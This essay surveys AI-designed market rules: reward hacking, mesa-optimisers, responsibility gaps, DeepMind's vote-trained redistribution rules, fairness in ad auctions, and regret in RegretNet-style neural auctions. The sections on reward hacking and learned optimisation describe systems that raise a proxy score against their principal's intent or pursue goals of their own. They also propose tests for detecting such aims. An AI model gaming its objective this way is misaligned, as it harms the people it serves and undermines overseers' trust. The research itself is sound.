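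People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase that later appears in her path, because she knows that she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward per box, and no penalty for breakage, knocks the vase over. Similarly, a human auctioneer told to raise as much money as she can would understand that she should not drive away the regular customers, but the auction search with captive bidders, like the robot, has only the objective it was given.

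Improving the measurable part of the reward can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who considered paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. A shopping site has a similar problem because it can count clicks within seconds but cannot easily tell whether shoppers trust it more.

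### When a better score means a worse result

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this danger precise. They compare policies, meaning complete ways of acting, and write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

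Moving from π to π′ then raises one of J₁ and J₂ and lowers the other. If J₁ is the score and J₂ measures what the principal wants, the search can improve the score while making the principal worse off.

In their example, somebody wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Score | Value to the owner |
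|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

If a cleaning robot's reward counts only the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its score but leaves the house dirtier. If the reward counted both the attic and the bedroom, no switch could do this, even though the kitchen would still be missing. Whether an omission is dangerous depends on how much the missing items are worth together, compared with each item that remains.

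The earlier pricing problem also contains a hackable pair. Suppose a city council wants its theatre to maximise welfare, but its contractor scores the program on revenue. Raising the price from 1 to 3 increases revenue from 1 to 1.5 but cuts welfare from 2 to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost impossible to avoid when policies may randomise freely. Two reward functions then avoid it only if they rank all policies identically or if one treats all policies as equally good. The proof relies on average reward being a weighted sum. If the weights in two such sums do not point in exactly the same direction, some small change in the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. Market rules with lotteries have the same structure, because their objective is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the table.

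Even a slight error in the weights makes it possible to raise the score while lowering the intended objective. Suppose the council wants a weight of 0.4 on revenue and 0.6 on welfare, but the contractor enters 0.1 and 0.9. A price of 1 scores higher than a price of 3 under both sets of weights. But replacing a price of 3 with a rule that charges 1 and turns away a tenth of buyers at random raises the score under the contractor's weights from 1.5 to 1.71 and lowers it under the council's from 1.5 to 1.44.

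A search that ran to the end would do no damage here, because it would stop turning buyers away and reach a plain price of 1, which is best by both formulas. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable pair does not guarantee hacking. Their definition counts even policies that no search is likely to find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle score badly by solving climate change instead, which makes its reward hackable but poses little danger. However, they cite experiments by Pan and others, who deliberately built imperfect rewards and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

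*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, because only a rescaled copy of the true reward would satisfy it. It argues that a better definition should separate reasonable proxies from formulas unrelated to the true reward, and should say how low the true reward must fall before hacking has occurred. In a market, an obvious threshold would be the results under the existing rules.

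### Can the rules have a goal of their own?

The search described so far selects rules by how well they meet an objective, but the rules do not themselves pursue it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish a system's purpose, which is what people or training optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in, because someone looked for an object that would do this, but the cap has no goal. By their definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

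Training can produce a system that is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call this system a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below", and call the training process the base optimiser. The two can have different objectives. Their example is a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a program that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

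A finished auction network takes bids and other data, passes them through fixed calculations, and returns winners and payments. It doesn't compare possible auctions to see which would raise more revenue, because that search took place in training. Taobao's system keeps producing new models from fresh records, but that search happens outside the live network and uses a score that staff control.

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour internal search. Training has P units of optimisation to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Building in the ability to do x units of search on the spot costs f(x) of those units, and the rest spreads evenly over the N situations. Each situation then gets

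(P − f(x))/N + x

units in total. Suppose P is 100 and every unit of built-in search costs 10. With two kinds of situation, leaving search out gives each one 50 units, while building in the maximum of ten units of search gives each one only 10. With fifty kinds, leaving it out gives each one 2 units and building in the maximum still gives 10. Varied surroundings therefore favour learned search. They also expect pressure for fast answers to work against it, and an advertising auction has to finish while a page loads.

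A tax planner that keeps setting rates as a population changes is a better candidate. Suppose it was trained in simulated towns where people could earn money only by building houses. Higher incomes and more houses would always have gone together, as doors and red things did in the mazes. In a town with other trades, the planner might adjust taxes to encourage building even when this made people poorer. It could do this without internal search if training had left it with fixed responses that favoured builders.

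A language model that proposes rules, reads the results and proposes again is taking part in a search. The score may come from outside the model, so that it generates candidates for someone else's objective. If it also judges candidates by its own standard, that standard probably predates the market, because the developer first trained the model for other work. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory and expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so their paper is not evidence that any particular planner or language model contains one.

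### Who answers for a rule that nobody chose

If the search determines what a rule is for, it may seem that nobody is responsible for the rule's effects. Matthias made the classic case for this worry in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker passes control to the operator through a manual that states what the machine will do. No manual can state this for a machine that keeps changing as it learns.

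One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this delay. Similarly, an auction that experiments with minimum prices could cause a small seller to lose a month's trade.

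Matthias describes a gradual loss of control. A traditional programmer writes every instruction. With a neural network, the designer can only test the result, because the numbers inside it cannot be interpreted directly. A system that learns while in use has to make mistakes to improve. In genetic programming, where simulated evolution produces a program, the designer does not write the code that solves the problem. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face situations in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

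Genetic programming is the closest of these to evolved market rules, but Matthias may be wrong to treat it as the greatest loss of control. If it produces a short program, people can read the program before they use it, which they cannot do with a large network. They would easily spot an absurd entry fee in an evolved auction, for example.

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts responses to responsibility gaps by whether people doubt that the gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or find them worrying. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* falls in the first group. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines create gaps and argues that some are welcome. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the dispute to an older disagreement about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment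 and blame.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that too many people are responsible rather than too few. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck still owes the family an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death. If a self-driving lorry hits someone, its engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all owe answers. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this as a genuine form of responsibility. He offers his account as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof.

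Kiener's argument leaves open who, if anyone, deserves blame. But it suits markets well, because a seller who loses a month's trade first needs someone who is obliged to explain what happened. The platform's managers and engineers put the auction into use, and they had an obligation to guard against such losses. Even if Kiener is wrong and nobody is responsible, it does not follow that the objective belongs to the optimisation process. The seller would have no one to hold to account, since a search algorithm cannot fill that role.

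### A faulty tool or a new aim

Against the selection view, defenders of the principal can say that a mismatch between score and intention is a malfunction of the principal's tool. Köhler's *Instrumental Robots* (2020) supports this by comparing AI systems that act under supervision with animals that people use as instruments. He argues that responsibility for what such a system does is simply responsibility for using an instrument.

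Millikan's theory supports this reply as much as it supports the selection view. She insists that a thing can fail to perform its function and still have it, as a diseased heart is still for pumping. She adds that a device working under abnormal conditions sometimes makes a product that cannot do its job. People build and keep design software because it finds rules that serve its users. If its simulated bidders cannot leave, it may produce a rule with a ruinous entry fee, but the rule's derived function would still be to raise money from real bidders. The whole rule gets that function from the history of the software, even though the fee has a different function in the history of the search.

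The idea of reward hacking also favours the principal, because a rise in the score counts as hacking only if somebody treats the other reward function as the true one. In the robot example, Skalse and colleagues use the owner's wish for a clean house as the standard, although nothing has gone wrong by the robot's own score.

"Malfunction" is still a slightly awkward word when every component works as intended. With the ten past buyers, the solver returned the right answer for the data it received. Neural auctions raise a similar problem when training underestimates regret. In such cases the fault lies in the data, the formula or the estimate, which are all part of the tool in a broad sense. Likewise, bad drafting is a fault in a contract and does not give the supplier a new purpose.

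The reply is less convincing if the principal discovers the mismatch and keeps it. Suppose a platform learns that its auction earns extra money by confusing small advertisers, and renews the auction for that reason. The confusion now helps explain why the auction survives, so it has become part of the auction's purpose. But the platform chose to renew the auction, so its own intention has changed and the objective is still the platform's.

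Both readings predict that rules will follow the score, so Taobao's tests with different weights cannot distinguish between them. A more revealing test would be to correct the score and resume the search. If the rules soon do well on the corrected score, the old one was only a setting. If the system keeps producing rules that suit the old score, it may have an aim of its own, though a network can also get stuck near its earlier solution. Training a fresh copy on the corrected score would help distinguish between these two explanations.

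Another test is to block the planner's usual route to the suspected aim. If the operator bans high entry fees, a planner that had only learned to charge them should not make up the lost revenue in another way. If it promptly raised the same amount through minimum bids or a withdrawal charge, that would suggest revenue was its aim. Training has to stop during the test, because otherwise the training process itself might find the new charge.

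Researchers would also need to look inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a planner is one. They also warned that networks were hard to interpret and that "optimiser" had no precise general definition. Researchers can at least ask a language model for its reasons, but its answer may not match the computation that chose the rule.

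## The view that the objective belongs to the people the rules govern

On this view, the people who live under the rules have authority over the objective, and a designer system should learn it from them. Even if researchers could establish exactly what a tax planner was optimising, and it matched the operator's instructions, taxpayers could still object that nobody had asked them what the taxes should achieve.

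People have the strongest claim to a say in what a set of rules is for when they cannot refuse those rules. Individual rationality, the guarantee that nobody loses by taking part, protects a theatre-goer reasonably well because she can spend the evening elsewhere. It protects a small seller much less if all the customers shop on one site, and a taxpayer cannot opt out at all.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) also object in *HCMD-zero* that designers often pick a goal arbitrarily, without regard to what participants might prefer. One of their examples is total welfare, which is meant to benefit everyone. A designer who maximizes the sum of everyone's utility has decided that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and participants who care more about equality may disagree.

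No experiment can prove these arguments, because they are about who ought to decide, but experiments can show whether a system can learn an objective from people and how much of the result comes from those people.

### An investment game with unequal players

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by training a system to design rules that people would vote for.

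Four people play ten rounds of a game. In each round a "head" player receives 10 coins and three "tail" players each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. Chance decides who is the head player, and the amounts stay fixed throughout. Everyone chooses how many coins to keep and how many to put into a public fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among the four. The researchers began with three ways of dividing it:

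- the strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share;
- the libertarian rule gives each player their own contribution plus its growth;
- the liberal egalitarian rule gives shares in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed.

Suppose the head player gives 5 of 10 coins and the tail players each give all 4 of theirs. The 17 coins grow to 27.2, and the rules divide them as follows.

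| Rule | Head player receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each of the rules had a drawback when 756 people played under them. With equal shares, a player who gives one coin gets back 0.4 of a coin, so each player does best by giving nothing and relying on the others, and contributions fell. Under the libertarian rule, a player gets back 1.6 coins for each coin given. Contributions rose, but players who started with more stayed ahead. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but head players facing poorer tail players did not increase their contributions. In the example, the head player gives 5 coins and gets back fewer than 4.

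### A designer trained on simulated votes

Reinforcement learning needs far more games than the team could run with people, so they built virtual players. Each was a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds, trained on about 4,000 sets of pilot data to predict how much a real person would contribute next.

The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilots, people's votes depended most on their relative payout, meaning what they received from the fund divided by the coins they started with. The team therefore wrote a formula for the probability that a player prefers rule A to rule B:

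1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 (R_A − R_B))),

where R_A and R_B are the player's relative payouts under each rule, added up over ten rounds.

The designer was a separate neural network that played the referee. In each round, it used everyone's starting coins and contributions to set each player's share of the fund. The team gave it no memory of earlier rounds, which made its rule simple enough to plot and describe. Its score was the number of virtual votes it won against a rival rule. The researchers chose the rival by holding a tournament among many blends of the three standard rules. The liberal egalitarian rule won, and they then adjusted the designer 10,000 times to win more votes against it.

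The resulting rule is broadly liberal egalitarian. It rewards players for the fraction of their coins they give, which helps those who started with little. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who gives less than about half, so free riders do badly whether they are rich or poor.

### How real people voted

New groups then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. They knew the referees only as A and B and had to work out from experience what each one rewarded. Afterwards they voted on which to have for a final four paid rounds. In all, 4,776 people took part in the first three experiments. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* reports these votes:

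| Rival | Votes for the learned rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested virtual players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The last rival rule was learned by the same method, except that the virtual players tried to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, it paid mostly the tail players, who have three of the four votes. Real head players responded by no longer contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the tail players. When all four players started with 10 coins, the two learned rules were about equally popular.

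The team also tested the learned rule against human referees, 61 former players who received up to an hour's training and £2 for every vote they won. Among 244 new players, in groups where the head player had 10 coins and the others 4, the learned rule won about 62 per cent of the votes. The human referees were too reluctant to punish head players who gave little, and they under-rewarded tail players who gave a large share of their few coins.

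The learned rule beat the liberal egalitarian rule narrowly overall, but its share of the vote differed widely between groups. In the preprint, it won 240 of 372 votes when everyone started equal, but only 162 of 372 when the tail players had 2 coins each. The published version pools the two most unequal settings and finds no reliable difference there. People in the most unequal groups may well have preferred the liberal egalitarian rule, which political philosophers had already described.

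### How much came from the voters

The researchers' voting formula strongly influenced the rule. Under the formula, one extra coin over the whole game raises a player's chance of voting for a rule from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent if the player has 2 coins a round, but only to about 53.5 per cent for the head player. A designer that maximises votes will therefore favour poorer players, as long as head players keep contributing. The formula was a simplification, though the pilot data supported it. In the real votes, relative payout was the only tested measure that mattered against every rival. But against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the statistical evidence was stronger for absolute payout, which the formula leaves out.

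The model also wrongly predicted that the learned rule would get about 51 or 52 per cent of the vote against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. The actual share ranged from 44 to 65 per cent. The researchers can reply that real people made the final decision, since a rule that pleased only virtual voters would have lost the real elections. Those elections are a good check on the finished rule, but voters could only choose between two rules and had no part in shaping either.

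In a follow-up with 1,656 people, Balaguer and colleagues reduced the researchers' role. At the start, each group played two games under a referee that divided the fund at random, then voted for the game it preferred. The rule was the same in both games, but they went differently because people behaved differently. The researchers used these votes to train a model of what people liked, without assuming that people cared about relative payout. The designer then competed against a copy of itself for the model's votes, and new groups tried the improved rule. After seven rounds of data collection, new participants preferred the resulting rule to a strong rival that had not been used in training.

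However, a rule trained this way may be open to manipulation. In the original study, each real vote added 25 percentage points to the chance of playing again under the chosen referee, so nobody could gain by voting for the one they liked less. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a future rule may act differently to influence it. The finished mechanism might then appear fair and popular because a few determined participants had distorted its training data.

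### Why votes, and what happens to minorities

Koster and colleagues argue that their method spares AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose an objective for each problem. It does spare them from deciding whether equality or productivity matters more. But they still decided that votes should settle the question, and another way of combining preferences can pick a different winner. Consider three rules for paying four people:

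| Rule | First three people | Fourth person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 each | 3 | 12 |
| B | 4 each | 0 | 12 |
| C | 1 each | 13 | 16 |

If people vote for whatever pays them most, B beats both A and C by three votes to one. C has the highest total, and A is best for the worst-off person. Someone has to choose among these standards before the participants' preferences can determine anything. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original study, acknowledge that researchers must decide which groups to sample and how to combine their preferences.

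Even "majority" only loosely describes what the designer maximised, which was the total number of votes rather than the number of elections won. A rule that wins 4–0 in half the groups and loses 3–1 in the rest gets 62.5 per cent of the votes but wins only half the elections.

Rule B also shows how a majority can use its votes against a minority. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* raises this danger and offers two replies. The first is that the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in the investment game, as in most real economies, so majority rule tends to help those who need it. The second is that where the disadvantaged are not the majority, designers could add protections for minorities to the objective, much as the law does.

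Neither reply fully answers the worry. The head player in the game was protected by the power to stop contributing, which is why the rule that favoured the tail players failed. A minority with nothing to withhold would not have that power. Someone also has to write any added protections, and if the majority writes the rules, it can leave them out. The preprint says that there are no straightforward solutions and neither recommends nor opposes such additions. A supporter of participants' authority probably has to accept some limits that a vote cannot remove, as most democracies do.

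Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated voting rules may help, as may choosing participants by lot to represent a population. They add that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives. In the original game, players could not explain their votes to each other or propose a compromise.

### From votes to welfare

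Several of the same researchers later trained a planner to maximise the total that players take home, instead of votes. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a shared pool that people can exhaust, like a fishery. The planner hands out resources from a pool of 200 units to four players, who may keep them or return some. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool can never exceed 200 units, and the game ends if it is empty. The researchers also gave the planner a memory, because a good decision in this game depends on what has happened so far.

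They tested it on 640 people in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of four rules. Each group played over 40 rounds. Equal handouts usually led to collapse, and only 5 per cent of groups finished with all four players still receiving resources. When handouts depended on how much each person had returned, 60 per cent of games lasted, but never with all four players. Someone who returned little received little the next time and so had less to give back. An equal mix of the two rules kept all four players going in 30 per cent of games.

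Under the learned planner, 65 per cent of games lasted, and 55 per cent of those still had all four players. The planner gave players more when the pool was full and temporarily cut off those who returned nothing. Players took home about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, the best of the others. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

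Koster and colleagues present the change of objective as an improvement because the planner now pursues people's actual long-term welfare instead of their reported preferences. The players were better off, but the researchers, not the players, had chosen total earnings as the objective. The researchers then studied the planner's behaviour and wrote a simpler, explainable rule that imitated it. This rule sustained the pool equally well, and players liked it better. They evidently cared about something besides total earnings, perhaps understanding the rules, which a score based on earnings alone does not measure.

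*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) considers people who exchange resources only with their neighbours in a network, so that each person is also a small local pool. It compares how equal and proportional sharing affect cooperation, sustainability and inequality, which are again standards that researchers chose.

### Who writes the fairness rule

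An auction can affect people who do not bid in it. In online advertising, advertisers bid for chances to show an ad to somebody. Kuo, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *ProportionNet*, cite research in which men saw ads for better-paid jobs than women who had made the same searches on Google. They wanted an auction that would maximise revenue without treating similar viewers so differently.

They began with RegretNet, a neural auction trained for revenue with a penalty for regret, and added a second penalty for unfairness. Let z_ij be the probability that advertiser i's ad goes to viewer j. For any two viewers j and k, the rule requires

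Σᵢ |z_ij − z_ik| ≤ d(j, k),

where d(j, k) is the largest difference in treatment that the designer will allow between them. Suppose one advertiser reaches two equally qualified job seekers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and another reaches them with 0.4 and 0.6. The differences add up to 0.4, so the auction breaks the rule if d is 0.1. The researchers write both the formula and the limit, and the viewers have no say in either.

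Peri, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *PreferenceNet*, try to learn the constraint from people instead. They call the existing definitions of fairness defensible but somewhat arbitrary. Their method works in these steps:

- People compare pairs of ad allocations and say which is fairer.
- An allocation counts as fair if it does well enough in these comparisons.
- A small neural network learns to predict the resulting labels and gives any allocation a score between 0 and 1.
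- RegretNet then trains as before, but also tries to raise this fairness score.
- At regular intervals, the small network adds allocations from the partly trained auction to its own examples and labels them itself.

The last step saves the cost of asking people again. It also means that some of the later "human" judgements come from the model.

Peri and colleagues surveyed 345 people in the United States without giving them a definition of fairness. Some respondents described something close to a formula, such as choosing the split nearest to 50/50. Others could only say, "I just clicked on what I thought was fair". Learning from comparisons lets both kinds of people contribute, which is an advantage over asking everyone for a definition.

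In auctions with two bidders and two items, all the test allocations counted as fair, and regret was low. But the test gave each allocation the label of the most similar one in the survey data, so it measured agreement with the survey, not whether people would approve of the finished auction. The learned auctions were also close to those produced by two written definitions of fairness, one of them the definition in ProportionNet, so asking people made little practical difference in this small setting.

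It could matter more when people disagree. Peri and colleagues mixed labels from three definitions of fairness and found no clear link between a definition's share of the labels and its influence on the auction. In one test, half the labels came from the equal-treatment rule used in ProportionNet and a quarter from a quota rule, which guarantees everyone a minimum share. The finished auction met the equal-treatment rule 62 per cent of the time and the quota rule 94 per cent. If those labels had come from real groups of people, the auction would have met the largest group's rule less often than the rule of a group half its size.

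The respondents were also neither the bidders nor, as far as anyone knew, the viewers of these ads. Peri and colleagues themselves call for involving stakeholders repeatedly as the model learns. A written constraint also has advantages over a survey. Kuo and colleagues point out that companies have a legal duty not to discriminate in ads for jobs, housing and some financial services. Respondents should not be able to vote that duty away, and a viewer who wants to challenge a written formula can read it. Learned judgements are better suited to questions of fairness that the law leaves open.

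### What the voters owned

The voters in the investment game had only some of the four kinds of ownership set out earlier. They did not state the objective, since the researchers wrote "win votes" into the score before anyone voted. They benefited from it more clearly than participants in any of the commercial auctions did, because the rule succeeded only by giving most of them something they preferred. The benefit was largely private, since the best predictor of a person's vote was which referee they thought would make them individually better off. The votes are therefore weaker evidence of what people considered fair for the group.

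They had little power to change the objective. A vote affected four more rounds for their own group, and nobody could reject both rules, propose a third or alter the designer's score. In the follow-up by Balaguer and colleagues, votes did change the rule, but for later groups. The LLM Economist, which simulates taxpayers, goes further by letting them vote on the planner.

The voters were not accountable for the rule either. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and separate developing a policy from putting it into effect, which they would leave to elected representatives. They also count the researchers' choice of rival rules as a way of keeping humans in control. With elected representatives in charge of taxes, people could vote out the officials who adopted a rule. Sellers and shoppers in a company's market have no such power. A platform could train its auction on their votes and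 still decide who votes, what the alternatives are and whether to keep the winning rule.

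## Neural auctions: does the search pursue the stated objective or a stand-in?

Both platforms and participants who choose an objective rely on a search to pursue it. Neural auctions are a good place to check whether the search does so, because their stated objective, the highest revenue at zero regret, is unusually exact. But training can only estimate regret, because no program can try every false bid. Researchers can later test the finished auction more thoroughly to see whether its revenue came from better rules or from false bids that training missed.

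### Why a second item is so hard

Myerson solved the single-item case in 1981. His rule converts each bid into an adjusted value, gives the item to the bidder with the highest adjusted value if it is positive, and charges that bidder the lowest bid that would still have won. For two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is a second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5, which earns 5/12, or about 0.417, on average.

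A second item complicates even a sale to one buyer. Suppose her values for the two items are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the pair is worth their sum to her. Selling the items separately at 0.5 each earns 0.5 on average. Selling them only as a pair, for about 0.82, earns 0.544. The best menu offers either item for about 0.67 or both for about 0.86, and earns roughly 0.55. A buyer of one item can only overstate or understate its value, but a buyer of two can also overstate one value while understating the other. The menu has to make every such lie unprofitable.

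With two buyers, the prices offered to one have to depend on the other's bids, and the two must never get the same item. Nobody has found a general formula. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) reports only one known exact solution for several bidders and several items under the strict version of incentive compatibility, and it covers two items with only two possible values for each.

The linear programs described earlier offer little help because they need a finite list of types. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) tried one with two bidders and three items, sorting each value into five bins. It had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. Its apparent revenue of 1.53 depended on rounding values to the nearest bin, which gave bidders a reason to lie and sometimes charged them more than the items were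 worth to them. A neural network trained in about nine hours earned 1.291, gave bidders much less to gain from lying, and did not overcharge them. Researchers now call this approach differentiable economics. They write the rules of a market as a neural network and train it by gradient descent, making small changes in the direction that most improves the score.

### How RegretNet works

Dütting and colleagues' system, RegretNet, has two networks, which both take all the bids as input. The allocation network gives the probability that each bidder receives each item. Its last step turns raw scores into shares that add up to one, with a dummy bidder taking whatever stays unsold, so the auction cannot sell an item twice. The payment network assigns each bidder a fraction between 0 and 1. Their own bid determines the value of what they expect to receive, and they pay that fraction of it. An honest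 bidder therefore never pays more than the allocation is worth to them, which guarantees individual rationality.

Nothing in this design stops bidders from gaining by lying. Dütting and colleagues handle that with a constraint on regret, which they define for bidder i as

rgtᵢ = E[ max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ].

Here vᵢ denotes the bidder's true values, v′ᵢ any alternative report, and v₋ᵢ the other bidders' reports. The utility uᵢ is the value to the bidder of what it receives minus its payment, and E is the average over all bidders' possible values. Regret cannot be negative, and the auction is incentive compatible when every bidder's regret is zero.

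The maximum is the hard part. With ten items and a thousand possible bids for each, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports. RegretNet therefore looks for good lies by gradient steps as well, in a search nested inside the main one:

- The program draws a batch of 128 sets of bidders' values.
- For each bidder, it takes a false report and improves it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most raises the bidder's utility.
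- It treats the gain from the resulting report as the regret.
- It adjusts both networks to reduce a loss that combines revenue and regret.
- It saves the false reports as starting points for the next time the same values come up.

The loss is

−revenue + Σ λᵢ rgtᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σ rgtᵢ)².

This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to impose constraints on a search. The multiplier λᵢ weights bidder i's regret against revenue. If λᵢ is 2 and the squared term is small, an adjustment that adds 0.01 to revenue improves the objective only if it adds less than 0.005 to regret. After every 100 batches, the program raises λᵢ by ρ times the bidder's estimated regret, and ρ grows as training goes on. Training therefore concentrates on revenue at first and on regret later.

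The stated objective remains maximum revenue at zero regret throughout, and these changing weights are a means of reaching it. But the multipliers respond only to the regret that the inner search finds, so a lie that it misses adds nothing to the loss and does not increase the penalty on regret.

For the single buyer with two items, RegretNet earned 0.554, above the maximum of 0.550 for a truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues attributed the excess to the remaining regret, which they measured at under 0.001. In *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) trained a different network, RegretFormer, on the same problem under two different limits on regret. It earned 0.556 with a regret of 0.00014 and 0.571 with a regret of 0.00075. In the second case, the revenue above 0.550 was 28 times the regret.

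Such a small regret can matter because regret measures what the bidder gains by lying, not what the seller loses. Suppose a buyer would gain 0.001 by pretending to want only one item, at a price of 0.67, instead of honestly buying both for 0.86. If she lies, the seller loses 0.19.

Dütting and colleagues also proved that, with enough samples, an auction with low regret on its training data will have low regret on new data. However, the theorem assumes that regret is calculated using the true maximum over all false reports, so it gives no guarantee when the search has failed to find that maximum.

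### Revenue that depends on honest bidding

A first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, shows how misleading a score can be. RegretNet can closely approximate this auction by favouring the highest bidder and setting the payment fraction near 1. Suppose again that two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both bid honestly, the seller receives the higher value, which averages 2/3.

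Real bidders would bid less than their values. Against a rival who bids truthfully, a bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b and gains v − b, so the best bid is v/2. This is also the best bid if the rival bids half their own value. When both do so, revenue is 1/3, half of what the seller would report by assuming that bidders bid their values.

The regret formula detects the problem if it is computed properly. It measures how much a bidder who knew the rival's bid could gain by lying instead of bidding honestly. A bidder with value v facing an honest rival with value w < v could bid just above w and gain v − w. If w is higher, no bid gains anything. The gap between the two values averages 1/3, and each bidder has the higher value half the time, so expected regret is 1/6 per bidder. The total, 1/3, equals the amount by which the honest score overstates revenue, though the two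 need not match in other auctions.

Now suppose that training compares this auction with Myerson's, which earns 5/12 with no regret. Let both bidders' multipliers be λ, and let d be the share of the true regret that the inner search finds. Leaving out the squared term, the first-price auction scores

2/3 − λd/3,

which beats 5/12 whenever λd is below 0.75. If the search finds all the regret, any multiplier above 0.75 rejects the first-price auction. If it finds only a tenth, the multiplier has to exceed 7.5, and it also rises more slowly because the updates depend on the same estimate. If the search finds nothing, no multiplier is high enough.

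A gradient search can easily miss a profitable lie. If a bidder has a value of 0.9 and its rival bids 0.6, the best lie gains almost 0.3. But a search that starts from a bid of 0.3 has no direction to follow, because slightly higher and lower bids also lose the auction and the gain stays at zero. A search from a single random starting point between 0 and 1 would get stuck this way 60 per cent of the time. Neural auctions have smoother rules, but they can have similar flat regions and false peaks, and each additional item adds another dimension to search.

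### Measuring regret again

You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, a preprint from January, re-measured the regret of several neural auctions. Besides RegretNet, they tested these two:

- ALGnet replaces the inner search with a network. Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, describes its training as a game between an auctioneer, which sets the rules, and a misreporter, which learns to produce profitable lies.
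- RegretFormer uses attention layers, which let the network weigh each bid against the same bidder's other bids and against rival bids for the same item. The designer also states a regret budget, such as 0.1 per cent of revenue, and the program adjusts the price of regret to meet it.

Researchers had tested some of these auctions much more thoroughly than others. RegretNet's standard test tries 1,000 random starting points and takes 2,000 steps from each, whereas RegretFormer's uses one starting point. When You et al. applied ALGnet's test settings to RegretFormer in an auction with three bidders and ten items, its measured regret rose from 0.00517 to 0.144. But the same settings lowered RegretNet's measured regret from 0.00162 to 0.0004, so borrowing another network's test settings is not a reliable fix.

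They therefore built a check that depends less on such settings. It changes a bidder's report for one item at a time, leaves the rest truthful, and tries a thousand possible bids. The largest gain from any one item is a lower bound on the bidder's regret, because a lie about one item is one of the lies the bidder could tell. For ALGnet, the bound was 0.00217, higher than the 0.00156 found by its usual test, so the usual test must have missed a better lie.

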